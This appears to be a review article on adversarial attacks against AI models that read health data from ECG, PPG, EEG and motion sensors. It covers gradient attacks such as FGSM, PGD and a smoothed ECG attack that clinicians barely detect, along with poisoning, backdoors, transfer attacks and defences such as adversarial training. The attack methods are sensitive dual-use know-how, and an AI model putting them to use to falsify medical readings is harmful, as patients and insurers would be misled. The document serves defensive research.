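# Adversarial attacks on AI that reads health and emotion from sensors, and the defences against them

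## How these systems work and where they can be attacked

Many devices now estimate a person's health or emotional state from signals the body gives off. A watch measures the pulse by using light to track blood volume (PPG), a chest patch records the heart's electrical activity (ECG), a headset records the brain's electrical activity (EEG), and a microphone or camera records the voice or face. Machine-learning models use these recordings to identify heart rhythms, detect falls, and estimate stress or emotion.

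In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021) reviewed attacks on these systems. They define physiological computing as any use of bodily data as live input to a computer. This includes brain-computer interfaces, health monitoring, identifying people by heartbeat or brain waves, automation that lightens an operator's load when the operator tires, and affective computing, which deals with emotion. Models interpret the data because there is too much for people to read. Heart monitoring in intensive care runs for days or weeks, and millions of people wear recording devices. Nearly all the attacks in the review involved EEG or ECG. They found none on emotion estimates from bodily signals, but saw no reason why the same methods would fail there.

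### One signal, from the wrist to the warning

Apple (2025) describes its watch's warning for high blood pressure in enough detail to trace the signal from start to finish. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the vessels of the wrist. The watch shines light into the skin, and the amount that comes back varies with the volume of blood. Electronics measure that light at regular intervals and store the measurements as numbers called samples. The resulting signal is called a photoplethysmogram (PPG), and the watch collects a 60-second segment of it about every two hours. The software uses an accelerometer, which measures movement, to keep only the segments recorded while the wearer was sitting still.

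A neural network then converts each segment into features, which are numbers that summarise its shape. Apple trained this network on a large set of recordings that had no blood-pressure values attached. A large network of this kind is called a foundation encoder when many other systems reuse its features. Linear models, which are weighted sums, turn the features into a risk score. Apple fitted these models with readings from home blood-pressure cuffs. The software drops scores from sleep, averages the rest over 30 days and notifies the wearer if the average is above a threshold. According to TechTarget's *Apple Watch launches new hypertension notification feature*, Apple recommends that users who are notified take cuff readings for seven days and share them with their healthcare providers.

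The output is often wrong even without an attack. Apple's validation study had usable data from 1,863 people without an earlier diagnosis. Cuff measurements showed that 585 of them had hypertension, and the feature notified 241 of those, a sensitivity of 41.2%. It correctly sent no notification to 1,179 of the other 1,278, a specificity of 92.3%. Apple had set the threshold to keep false alarms rare, which meant missing more cases.

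The later stages of this design happen to weaken some attacks. A waking day yields perhaps eight segments and a 30-day window about 240, so one false segment moves the average by roughly 1/240 of the change in its own score. The week of cuff readings then gives a check that does not depend on the watch. Other devices leave no time for such a check. Wu and colleagues describe an epilepsy implant that recognises the pattern before a seizure and delivers an electrical pulse to stop it. The harm an attack can do therefore depends at least as much on what follows the output as on the model.

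### Points of entry

An attacker can change the physical signal that reaches the sensor. A crude way is to put the sensor on somebody else. A subtler way is signal injection, which uses sound, light or electromagnetic fields to make the sensor report something false. Encryption stops neither attack, because the device encrypts the false reading and delivers it intact.

Attackers can also exploit the device and its links. A phone app that recommends insulin doses may receive glucose values from a separate meter through a cloud service, and a weakness anywhere along that route lets someone substitute other values. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, examined 15 medical devices that use machine learning and judged 11 of them susceptible to such false data, with possible consequences ranging from loss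 of sight to death. They based this on known weaknesses in meters, phones, cameras and other connected equipment, and on published attacks on similar kinds of model. The study therefore identifies a plausible route into each of the 11 devices, which is weaker evidence than a successful attack. It does establish that an attacker can reach a model without compromising the device that runs it. Mitra and colleagues also cite a study of adverse events with such devices in which more than 80% of the reports involved missing or faulty data capture, so investigators may mistake an attacker's false reading for a common fault such as a loose electrode.

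Most laboratory attacks are made at the model's input. The researcher edits the samples in a recorded file and passes the result straight to the model, which is convenient and gives exact control. However, this skips the question of how anyone would get those edits into a working device, which would take, for example, malicious software on the phone or control of the data link. The results are therefore much weaker evidence about how vulnerable the product is than about how vulnerable the model is.

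The remaining routes of attack arise before the device reaches its user. Someone who contributes recordings to a training set can submit false ones or attach false labels to real ones. This may simply make the model worse, or it may give the model a backdoor, a hidden rule that produces the attacker's chosen output whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. A developer who builds on another organisation's pre-trained model inherits anything that the organisation, or someone who tampered with the model's files, put in it. Attackers can also use a public model to compute attacks on private models built on it. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) concerns attacks of this kind that use public EEG encoders.

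Some monitors keep adjusting themselves after release, which also exposes the feedback they receive to attack. *ConformalShift* (2026) targets the order in which an adaptive ECG monitor receives feedback events, without altering the signal or the model. It argues that robustness tests should also cover delay and ordering. Apple's blood-pressure algorithm would not face this problem, because the company locked it after development and it does not learn from new data.

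### What the attacker can do and know

The usual vocabulary for these attacks comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which divides them by the stage at which they happen (NIST, 2025). An evasion attack alters the inputs to a trained model, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. A poisoning attack interferes with training, most often by inserting or changing training data. NIST also counts direct tampering with a model's parameters as poisoning, which covers tampering by a corrupted supplier. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), the agency's November 2026 public draft of a new edition, again sorts attacks by stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

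What an attacker can do depends heavily on what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and can calculate exactly how the output responds to any change in the input. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the parameters and may only be able to submit inputs and observe outputs. Wu and colleagues explain that this can be enough, because the attacker can train a substitute model on the observed outputs, attack the substitute with full knowledge of it, and use the results against the original. This is called a transfer attack. Grey-box attacks fall between the two, but definitions vary. For Wu and colleagues, a grey-box attacker knows some training data but not the architecture, while NIST's examples include an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. It is therefore safer to compare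 attacks by what the attacker knew than by these labels.

An attack also needs a limit, because an attacker who could replace a whole ECG with another patient's could obtain almost any diagnosis. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change to the input that they assume the attacker can make. The most common kind limits the change to each sample separately. With ε at 10 microvolts, an attacker can raise or lower any or all points of an ECG by up to 10 microvolts each, about a hundredth of the height of a typical heartbeat's main spike. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a rationale for budgets this small. A change below the precision of the sensor carries no information about the world, so a classifier should give the same answer with or without it.

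*SCAR* (2025) argues that ECG research borrowed its limit on the size of changes from work on images, and that a limit of 10 microvolts excludes the forgeries that matter in a clinic. A heartbeat redrawn into a different but biologically plausible shape could mislead the physician as well as the model, and the change would far exceed that limit. The objection seems right, and it applies to defences as much as to attacks. A model proven safe for every change up to ε may still fail on a natural-looking forgery twenty times larger.

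### The arithmetic of a small change

To train a model is to adjust its parameters so as to reduce the loss L, a number that grows as the output departs from the correct label. A white-box attacker runs the same machinery in the other direction, holding the parameters still and calculating how L responds to the input. The answer is the gradient, ∇L, which has one entry for each sample. A positive entry means that raising the sample raises the loss; a negative entry means that lowering it does. Goodfellow and colleagues built the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, on this quantity:

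x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original recording, x′ is the altered one, and "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, depending on whether the entry is positive, negative or zero. Every sample that affects the loss moves by the full budget in the direction that increases it. The sizes of the entries don't matter because the budget caps each sample separately, so moving one sample less doesn't let the attacker move another more.

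Many small changes to a recording can together flip a classifier's decision. For example, a classifier might multiply each of a recording's 1,000 samples by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and add up the products, with a positive total meaning "normal" and a negative total meaning "abnormal". Suppose one recording scores +0.3, and an attacker can change each sample by up to 0.05. The attacker lowers every sample that has a positive weight by 0.05 and raises every sample that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change takes 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 off the score. All 1,000 changes take off 0.5, so the score falls from +0.3 to −0.2 and the classifier labels the recording "abnormal".

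Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If a coin toss sets the direction of each change, the net change in the score is typically 0.0005 × √1,000, or about 0.016. The original score is above zero by about 19 times that amount, so random noise of this size will almost never flip the answer.

When an attacker can change each sample by at most ε, longer recordings favour the attacker. With n samples and weights of average size m, the worst-case shift is ε·m·n, which grows in proportion to the length of the recording, while the random shift grows only with the square root of the length. If the weights are of similar size, the worst-case shift is about √n times the random shift. That is roughly 32 times for 1,000 samples, and 95 times for the 9,000 samples of a 30-second ECG taken at 300 samples a second.

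Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same contrast in experiments on images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.25. The error rate of a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% under attack. A neural network for all ten digits got 89.4% of the attacked images wrong. Training such a network on randomly perturbed digits hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Adversarial training, which here meant training the network on FGSM examples with their correct labels, reduced the rate to 17.9%. For wearable devices, this suggests that a wristband's ability to cope with sweat, a loose strap and electrical hum is poor evidence of how it will hold up against an attacker who chooses the changes.

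The sum above proves that a model can be fragile without being complicated, but it may not explain why a particular deep network is fragile. FGSM does fool deep networks, and Goodfellow and colleagues thought this was because such networks behave almost linearly around any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found it false in the networks it examined. Moving in the FGSM direction crossed more changes of slope than moving in a random direction did.

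A single long step is imprecise when the gradient changes along the way, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones. Each round recomputes the gradient, moves every sample a small step in the harmful direction, and brings any sample that is now more than ε from its original value back to that limit (the "projection"). On the linear classifier above, PGD does no better than a single step. With steps of 0.01, the score drops by 0.1 a round, reaches −0.2 after five rounds and stays there, because every sample has moved by the full ε. On a deep network, PGD is stronger than the single-step attack.

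How strong, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tried to find out by brute repetition. For each of five images they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better than PGD, while granting that isolated worse points might exist. They also wrote attack and defence as a single problem:

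minimise over θ: the average of [ maximum over δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, δ for the attacker's change and y for the correct label. The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates. The outer minimum is adversarial training, which looks for parameters that let even the worst permitted change do little damage. Mądry and colleagues trained two networks this way. Under the strongest attacks they tested, most of them white-box, the network for handwritten digits was still right more than 89% of the time, but the one for small colour photographs was right only 46% of the time. Against weaker black-box and transfer attacks, the figures were above 95% and 64%.

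That 18-point gap on the photographs, for the same network, is a reason to distrust any robustness figure reported without a description of the attacker. NIST notes that the field has a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. The fair test is an adaptive attack, which its designers build with full knowledge of the defence.

### Who might attack

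The user often has the best access. Someone wearing a wristband fully controls the physical signal and could falsify readings to earn an insurer's discount, hide fatigue from an employer, or obtain or avoid a diagnosis. A partner, carer or colleague may be able to handle the device for a few minutes. Criminals after money would more likely attack through the network, where one weakness can expose many devices at once. Employees of a hospital or manufacturer may know the model's parameters. Wu and colleagues give such an insider as an example of a white-box attacker, and a customer who buys a commercial brain-computer interface and experiments on it as an example of a black-box attacker. People who supply recordings can poison a training set, and companies that supply models or code can tamper with them before delivery. The manufacturer's own testers also act as attackers, because they need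 white-box attacks to measure the worst case.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Companies that sell such devices want people to trust them, and offer security, among other things, in return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* treats trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. A system has to earn trustworthiness through its performance, and people can trust a system that isn't trustworthy even when nobody has been careless. Trust is justified when it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when its object is trustworthy. If a patient has read a sound validation study and relies on a monitor with an undiscovered backdoor, their trust is justified but not well-grounded.

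Many philosophers would hesitate to say that people trust a monitor. On their view, people only rely on devices, which cannot betray them, and save their trust for the makers. Engineers use the word more loosely. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the agency is now revising, applies trustworthiness to AI systems themselves and lists seven characteristics. A trustworthy system gives valid and reliable results, is safe, withstands attacks and mishaps, protects privacy and keeps harmful bias in check. People can also understand how it reaches its outputs, and someone is openly accountable for what it does. The document includes adversarial examples and data poisoning among common security concerns.

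Whether protection from attack is necessary for trustworthiness remains to be tested, but it is clearly not sufficient. Even if nobody could tamper with the blood-pressure feature, it would still have missed 344 of the 585 people with hypertension in Apple's study. NIST also calls systems that are secure but inaccurate undesirable.

The first half of the claim, that a system must be protected against attack to be trustworthy, is open to dispute, and NIST's text supports both sides. It says that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics, which would make an unprotected system untrustworthy. But it uses the phrase "necessary condition" only for being valid and reliable, and it adds that the characteristics rarely all apply in every setting. A sleep tracker that nobody has reason to attack might deserve its owner's trust without any defences. Much also depends on who is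 relying on the device, and for what. A stress reading that the wearer can fake at will may be good enough for the wearer but useless to the wearer's employer. The claim therefore has to be tested on particular cases, each with an attacker who has a motive, a change that the attacker could really make, and someone who would be harmed by believing the output. An unprotected system that met all three conditions and still deserved to be relied on would refute the claim.

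## Heart-rhythm classifiers fooled by altered ECGs

Errors by a heart-rhythm classifier can harm patients, and somebody may profit from them. A hospital ECG usually records the heart's voltage from twelve angles, called leads, while a watch or chest patch records one. A normal beat starts with a small bump, the P wave, followed by the tall spike of the QRS complex and then the T wave. In atrial fibrillation, the heart's upper chambers fire abnormally fast, the P wave disappears and the spikes come at irregular intervals. The condition raises the risk of stroke, and if the model wrongly classifies a patient's ECG as normal, the patient may miss treatment.

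### A change smooth enough to pass

In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) showed how to fool a heart-rhythm classifier with ECG changes that physicians hardly notice. The journal version, *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2020, and later ECG studies use its attack as a standard test.

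Han and colleagues used 8,528 single-lead ECG recordings from a public 2017 competition, each between 9 and about 60 seconds long. The set contained 5,076 normal rhythms, 758 cases of atrial fibrillation, 2,415 other rhythms and 279 recordings that were mostly noise. They trained a 13-layer convolutional network, which slides small learned filters along the trace, on nine-tenths of the recordings, and it classified about 88% of the rest correctly. They then altered recordings to try to make the network label atrial fibrillation as normal and give every other class any wrong label.

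Ordinary PGD could do this, but it left visible square-edged steps in the ECG trace, which no heart produces. PGD limits the change to each sample to a budget ε, here 10 microvolts, and many samples end up changed by exactly +ε or −ε. Where the attack pushes two neighbouring samples in opposite directions, the change jumps by as much as 2ε in 1/300 of a second.

Smoothing the finished attack would not solve the problem. A change that alternates between +10 and −10 microvolts averages out to almost nothing, and the attack disappears with the artefact. Han and colleagues therefore put the smoothing inside the search:

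x′ = x + ⅕ (δ ∗ K₁ + δ ∗ K₂ + … + δ ∗ K₅)

Here δ is a raw change, and "∗ K" replaces each of its values with a weighted average of the values around it. The five sets of weights are bell-shaped and span 5 to 19 samples, or about 17 to 63 milliseconds. PGD adjusts δ but calculates the loss on x′, so it searches for raw changes that still mislead the classifier after smoothing. Each set of weights adds up to 1, so the smoothed change can't exceed the budget either.

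After this attack, the network misdiagnosed 74% of the test recordings that it had first classified correctly. Medical Xpress (2020) reported the figure as the share of normal ECGs misread as atrial fibrillation, but it covers all four classes and excludes recordings that the network had already got wrong. If the network classified about 88% of all test recordings correctly before the attack, it would still have classified roughly 23% (0.88 × 0.26) correctly afterwards.

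Two clinicians, one a heart-rhythm specialist, then compared 250 altered recordings with their originals. On average, they judged that the two recordings belonged to the same class in 246.5 of the pairs, or 98.6%. They thought the alteration had changed the diagnosis in the other 1.4%. The paper also gives 98.6% as the network's error rate on these signals, which makes sense only if all 250 had already fooled it.

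In a harder test, the two clinicians tried to pick out the altered recording from each of 100 pairs. They were right 95% of the time for ordinary PGD and 62% of the time for the smooth attack. Guessing would give 50%. On the smooth attack, the rhythm specialist scored 65% and the other clinician 59%. If each judged all 100 pairs, someone guessing would score at least 59% about once in 23 tries and at least 65% about once in 570, so the specialist probably did see a difference. Lior Jankelson, the study's senior author, slightly overstated the result when he said in Healio's *Safety, reliability crucial in AI development for ECG readings* (2020) that a human reader would see no difference. But a physician in a clinic has no clean copy to compare with, and would presumably do worse.

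The attack works with many variations of the same altered waveform. Starting from one successful example, Han and colleagues added small random noise, smoothed the result and repeated this 1,000 times. The network misclassified all 1,000 versions. Splicing two of them together where their traces crossed also fooled it. A defender therefore can't rely only on a list of known bad recordings.

The attack is limited mainly by access, because the attacker has to edit the digital recording between the sensor and the model. The researchers acknowledged that this would be difficult with a real device, according to Medical Xpress. In the journal abstract, they therefore call for particular care where someone may have altered the ECGs and has an incentive to cause a wrong answer. Insurance is the obvious example, since a clinic that bills for treatment may hold the recordings itself. As a defence,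 Han and colleagues recommend technical guarantees that nobody has tampered with the data between the device and the analysis. These would stop a dishonest clinic from editing a recording, but would not protect against a false signal at the electrode.

Vulnerability to these attacks may matter even when there is no attacker. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, argue that a model so easily fooled must rely on patterns that happen to accompany a diagnosis in the training data, and that a change in recording conditions could accidentally disrupt those patterns. Random noise is unlikely to do this because random changes mostly cancel out. A new electrode or an update to the filtering software is more worrying because it alters every recording in the same way.

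### When the attacker doesn't know the timing

An attacker who adds a signal during an ECG recording, rather than editing the saved file, must allow for the recording starting at any point in the heartbeat. In *ECGadv*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) designed changes to work wherever they fell in the heartbeat. At each step of the search, they averaged the gradient over random time shifts and followed that average. They also removed from the changes the frequencies that ECG devices normally filter out, so that the attack would not rely on them.

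The researchers computed each change from one recording and added it to 100 others of the same class, with 200 random shifts. The classifier gave the chosen wrong label 99.64% of the time on average. A change fitted to one person's ECG worked on someone else's partly because rhythms repeat and recordings of one class share a common shape. Size also helped, because the search set a minimum for the change as well as a maximum, to make sure that it would work under most shifts. These results therefore provide little evidence about changes as small as 10 microvolts.

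When Chen, Huang and colleagues shortened the alteration in stages from 30 seconds to five, the attacks' success fell sharply for most pairs of classes. The exceptions were mostly attacks aimed at "other rhythm", a broad class that is easy to trigger. This suggests that defenders could require the same finding in several separate recordings before acting on it, which forces an attacker to stay close to the patient for longer.

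All of these attacks were white-box and used stored data, as the team had no equipment for a physical test. Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, built a signal generator and fed altered beats into an ECG sensor. They changed the diagnosis in 3 to 5 of 40 attempts over two minutes, or about one time in ten. Their classifier judged single beats, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the drop is large enough to make a 99% success rate on stored files a poor predictor of success against a physical sensor.

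### Training on the worst case

The standard defence is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues formulated as a min–max problem of finding the parameters θ with the lowest average loss under the worst change within ε. For each batch of recordings, the developer runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the parameters so that the network labels the altered recordings correctly. The developer has to recompute the attack for each batch because these adjustments change the network.

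Adversarial training is slow. With ten PGD steps, each adjustment takes about eleven gradient calculations, where ordinary training takes one. It can also reduce accuracy on unaltered recordings, by amounts that vary a good deal. Wiedeman and Wang added adversarial training to groups of three networks. On the single-lead recordings that Han and colleagues had used, accuracy on unaltered recordings fell only from 83.8% to 83.4%. On 12-lead recordings with nine possible diagnoses, it fell from 80.3% to 58.4%, so a hospital using this defence against a possible attack would accept about 22 more errors in every 100 ordinary patients. Wiedeman and Wang attributed this larger drop to limited capacity, because a network of the same size has to fit a more complicated boundary between more classes.

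The perturbation budget ε is a third limitation. The inner maximum covers only changes up to ε, and accuracy falls when changes are larger. The table gives Wiedeman and Wang's single-lead results under the smooth attack. Their adversarially trained networks were trained only on changes of up to 10 microvolts.

| Group of three networks | Clean | 10 µV | 50 µV | 100 µV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.8% | 68.9% | 3.3% | 0.6% |
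| Decorrelated | 84.4% | 68.5% | 12.1% | 1.6% |
| Decorrelated, split by frequency | 85.6% | 67.1% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training | 83.4% | 79.5% | 59.2% | 17.2% |
| Decorrelated, adversarial training | 80.1% | 77.4% | 62.4% | 29.0% |

At 50 microvolts, the adversarially trained group still does far better than the ordinary one, so the protection fades gradually beyond ε. At 100 microvolts, the adversarially trained group is wrong five times out of six.

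Han and colleagues also objected that training on adversarial examples protects only against known attack methods. Jankelson made a similar point to Healio, saying that the developer would have to anticipate every kind of noise. They are partly right. *SCAR*, whose attack redraws the heartbeat with one smooth pattern for all patients, compared two ways of training against it. Networks trained on PGD examples scored 90.2% against the smooth pattern. Networks trained only on the smooth pattern scored 2.98% against PGD-style noise, no better than an undefended network. This may be partly because PGD can produce any change within the budget, including smooth ones, whereas the second group of networks had seen nothing like PGD's jagged changes. Developers therefore need to train on a broad enough set of changes, but they don't need to foresee every attack. Training on both kinds of example kept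 the 90.2% and brought accuracy on unaltered ECGs to 71.2%, which is still modest for a diagnostic tool.

### Networks that fail differently

Wiedeman and Wang wanted a defence that needs less computation. If three networks learn different features, a change that fools one may not fool the others, and a physician can take their disagreement as a warning. But networks trained on the same task tend to learn similar features and share the same weaknesses unless they are trained to differ.

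They used two methods to make the networks differ. The first, decorrelation, trains the networks one after another and penalises each for having features that a linear formula could predict from those of an earlier network. If R² is the share of the variation that the formula predicts, the penalty is essentially −log(1 − R²). It is zero when the features are unrelated, 0.69 when R² is 0.5 and 2.3 when R² is 0.9. The second method splits the signal by frequency. One network receives the whole ECG, and the other two receive complementary sets of frequencies that add up to the original. Decorrelation added about ten minutes to a training time of nearly six hours per network, and splitting the signal added almost no time.

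The measure of disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Suppose two networks assign a probability of 1 to atrial fibrillation and the third assigns a probability of 1 to a normal rhythm. Their average prediction is two-thirds to one-third, which has an entropy of 0.64, while each separate prediction has an entropy of zero, so the disagreement is 0.64. If all three networks had predicted two-thirds to one-third, the disagreement would be zero, because their predictions would be identical, though uncertain.

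As the table shows, separating the networks does little to keep the labels right, but it makes errors easier to flag. Wiedeman and Wang measured how often a group was uncertain when it was wrong, averaged over all possible thresholds for "uncertain". Under PGD at 50 microvolts, the ordinary group scored 16% and the group with both measures scored 68%. On the 12-lead data at the weakest attack, the scores were 27% and 64%, with no loss of accuracy on clean recordings. In a simulated clinic where half the 12-lead recordings had been attacked and physicians took over the most uncertain cases, the group with both measures left the fewest errors overall. The simulation assumed that the physicians were always right.

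Wiedeman and Wang tested the defence against an attack that was only partly adaptive. The attacker knew all three networks and targeted each in turn, which tests whether the labels stay correct. But an attacker who knew that disagreement sends a recording to a physician would look for a change that pushes all three networks towards the same wrong answer. Wiedeman and Wang didn't try that, so they measured the warning scores, which are the point of the method, only against attacks that weren't designed to avoid a warning.

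Wiedeman and Wang's attack may also have been weak because it took fewer steps. They contrast the 74% of Han and colleagues with an error rate of only 33% for their own ordinary group at the same budget, and conclude that three networks are harder to fool than one. Their 33% includes recordings that the group got wrong without any attack, while the 74% counts only answers that were correct before the attack. Measured the second way, the smooth attack changed about 18% of the group's correct answers to wrong ones. That makes the contrast even greater, but Han and colleagues ran 60 steps against one network, whereas Wiedeman and Wang shared 20 steps among three.

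### Limiting how far a change can spread

A different approach is to build the network so that small changes can't add up. Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification*, did this in the last stage of a network called CASLCNet. An ordinary artificial neuron computes a weighted sum, and in a sum a thousand tiny changes can add up to a large one. Their neurons compute a distance instead:

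u = max over j of |xⱼ − wⱼ| + b

Each neuron compares every input xⱼ with a stored value wⱼ, takes the largest difference, and adds a constant b. If no input changes by more than d, no difference can change by more than d, so the output can't either. A function with this property is called 1-Lipschitz, and stacking layers of these neurons preserves the property. If the winning class's score leads the runner-up's by more than 2d, changing each input by at most d cannot reverse the decision.

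However, the guarantee covers only the input to this last stage. A conventional network first turns the ECG into 512 features, and nothing there stops a small change in the recording from becoming a large change in the features. Channel suppression is meant to deal with this. Each feature comes from a channel, and Chen, Si and colleagues saw that altered recordings often activate channels that clean ones seldom use. A small extra classifier learns which channels matter for each class and turns the others down. It uses the correct label during training, but afterwards it has to rely on its own guess, which an attacker could also try to influence.

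The paper combines both parts with a form of adversarial training. On single heartbeats from the MIT-BIH database, with five classes and a training budget of 0.1 on rescaled signals, clean accuracy was 92.4%. Under PGD, accuracy was 85.3% at the training budget, 53.3% at twice that budget and 23.2% at three times. The paper's headline figure of 91.03% doesn't reflect this steep drop because it leaves out the two larger budgets, although the paper gives 0.3 as the upper limit. The figure is a composite, and the published accuracies reproduce it exactly as the geometric mean of the clean accuracy and the average accuracy for budgets up to 0.1.

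The 12-lead results look better but deserve more suspicion. Clean accuracy on 450 test recordings was 84.9%, and PGD with 100 steps at the training budget of 0.01 left it unchanged. A related attack called MI-FGSM, which carries momentum from one step to the next, cut it to 61.3% at the same budget. PGD should have come close to that, so it evidently missed changes that would have fooled the classifier. Accuracy also rose slightly, to 86.4%, as the smooth attack grew to ten times the training budget, which is another bad sign. The distance neurons may be the cause, because only the largest difference affects their output. The gradient is therefore zero for every other input and gives an attacker little information. A defence that only hides the gradient tends to fail against an attacker who finds another route. Chen, Si and colleagues reported no attack designed for their network. Until someone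 runs one, 61% is a better estimate than 85% of the network's accuracy under attack at this budget, though it is only an upper limit.

### Newer results

Adversarial training still looks hard to beat in more recent work. Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, compared several defences against the smooth attack on PTB-XL, a large public set of 12-lead ECGs. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a model finds more cases and raises fewer false alarms. An undefended network fell from 0.796 to 0.532 under attack. Smoothing the signal first barely helped, raising the score to 0.541. An adversarially trained network scored 0.712 under attack. It scored 0.795 on clean recordings, almost the same as the undefended network, which suggests that the heavy loss in the 2024 12-lead experiment isn't inevitable. However, it was trained on the same kind of attack that was used to test it.

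Jia and Liao's own method scored 0.632. It separates the heartbeat's waves from the rest of each recording and bases the diagnosis on the waves. Jia and Liao offer a proof that disturbances don't affect the separated representation, but the proof treats the network as linear and covers only changes outside the waves, and an attacker can alter the waves themselves. They also write that the method matches the certified robustness of randomised smoothing, a defence that averages the answers to many noisy copies of an input. The two F1 scores are equal, but only randomised smoothing comes with a certificate. The paper reports no adaptive attack on the new method.

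CardioDefense, which cleans the signal before the network classifies it, scored 0.384, the lowest in the comparison and worse than no defence at all. Jia and Liao say this is because such cleaning leaves smooth changes in place. Their comparison doesn't include one alternative to plain adversarial training. *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training* (2022) adapted defensive distillation, in which one network learns from another's output probabilities, and reported better results than adversarial training alone.

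Other researchers are trying to make adversarial training more selective. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) deals with children who have congenital heart disease, a group with few recordings to learn from. Its method selects ECGs close to the boundary between two diagnoses and creates realistic altered versions of them. This focus is reasonable because borderline ECGs need the least alteration to change the classifier's diagnosis.

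*Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning in Cardiology*, a review from November 2026, found that few cardiovascular studies offer guarantees of robustness or test their models under attack. Some attacks also fall outside the min–max problem. The attack in *ConformalShift*, for example, reorders feedback, so a developer has no altered recording to train on.

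## Attacks that carry over between models, from motion sensors to brain-signal encoders

Most of the attacks on heart-rhythm classifiers used the model's parameters, which a manufacturer can keep private. Transfer attacks don't need the target model's parameters. They often work because models trained for the same task on similar data tend to rely on similar features of the signal.

The linear classifier described earlier, with 1,000 weights of +0.01 or −0.01, shows roughly how similar the models need to be. A budget of 0.05 per sample lowered its score by 0.5. Suppose the manufacturer's model has weights of the same size, and 90% of them have the same sign as the attacker's. The attacker's changes then lower the manufacturer's score by 0.0005 on each of 900 samples and raise it by the same amount on each of the other 100. The net drop is 0.4, enough to turn a score of +0.3 into −0.1. If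 only 75% of the signs agree, the drop is 0.25 and the attack fails, but doubling the budget doubles the drop and the attack succeeds. If half the signs agree, as they would by chance, the changes cancel out whatever the budget. Larger changes can therefore make up for a partial match between the models, so a transfer result is hard to interpret without knowing the budget.

### Motion sensors

Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, measured how well attacks transfer between models that recognise activities such as walking and sitting from accelerometer readings. They used three public sets of recordings. In the UCI set, 30 people wore a phone at the waist in a laboratory. In MHEALTH, ten people wore sensors on the chest, right wrist and left ankle. In Daily Log, seven people carried a phone and a watch through their ordinary routine. They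 cut the recordings into windows of 2.56 seconds and rescaled all values to between −1 and 1.

They first computed attacks on a neural network and tried them on five other kinds of classifier trained on the same data. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce the answer the attacker chose, here "sitting". The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the five classifiers for a repeated version of FGSM similar to PGD.

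| Recordings | Any wrong answer | "Sitting" |
|---|---|---|
| UCI | 84–90% | 25–42% |
| MHEALTH | 80–86% | 5–72% |
| Daily Log | 52–80% | 0–6% |

The attack allowed large changes of up to 0.5 in either direction, a quarter of the full range. It altered 45 summary statistics of each window rather than the samples, so a real attacker would still have to find a motion signal that produced the altered statistics.

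Attacks that made smaller changes transferred less well. The Carlini–Wagner method looks for the smallest change that flips the source model's answer. On the UCI data, it fooled the source network every time but fooled the other classifiers only 7% to 44% of the time. This is probably because a change that barely crosses one model's boundary between two answers often falls short of another's.

Sah and Ghasemzadeh then trained pairs of networks on different people. Untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer, still transferred well, but targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen answer, mostly failed. Transfer between body positions varied more. At best, untargeted attacks computed on a wrist model fooled a chest model more than 90% of the time, and targeted attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time. From chest to ankle, untargeted attacks succeeded at most 40% of the time and targeted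 attacks almost never did. From ankle to wrist, untargeted attacks succeeded up to 98% of the time and targeted attacks never did.

Sah and Ghasemzadeh attribute the wrist-to-chest result to the two sensors being close together, but three pairs of positions are too few to establish that. The attack also always targeted the label "sitting", so a chest model that tended to classify unfamiliar signals as "sitting" would have produced the same result. The test is artificial too, because someone attacking a chest device would start from chest recordings. The test instead used altered wrist recordings, and the chest model classified only 24% of the unaltered ones correctly.

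Transfer between datasets was the hardest. With a budget of 0.1, attacks computed on a UCI model almost never fooled an MHEALTH model. With a budget of 0.9, which can push a mid-range value almost to either end of the scale, the best untargeted attack succeeded 40% of the time, and no targeted attack succeeded. From Daily Log to UCI, the best results were 83% for untargeted attacks and 12% for targeted ones.

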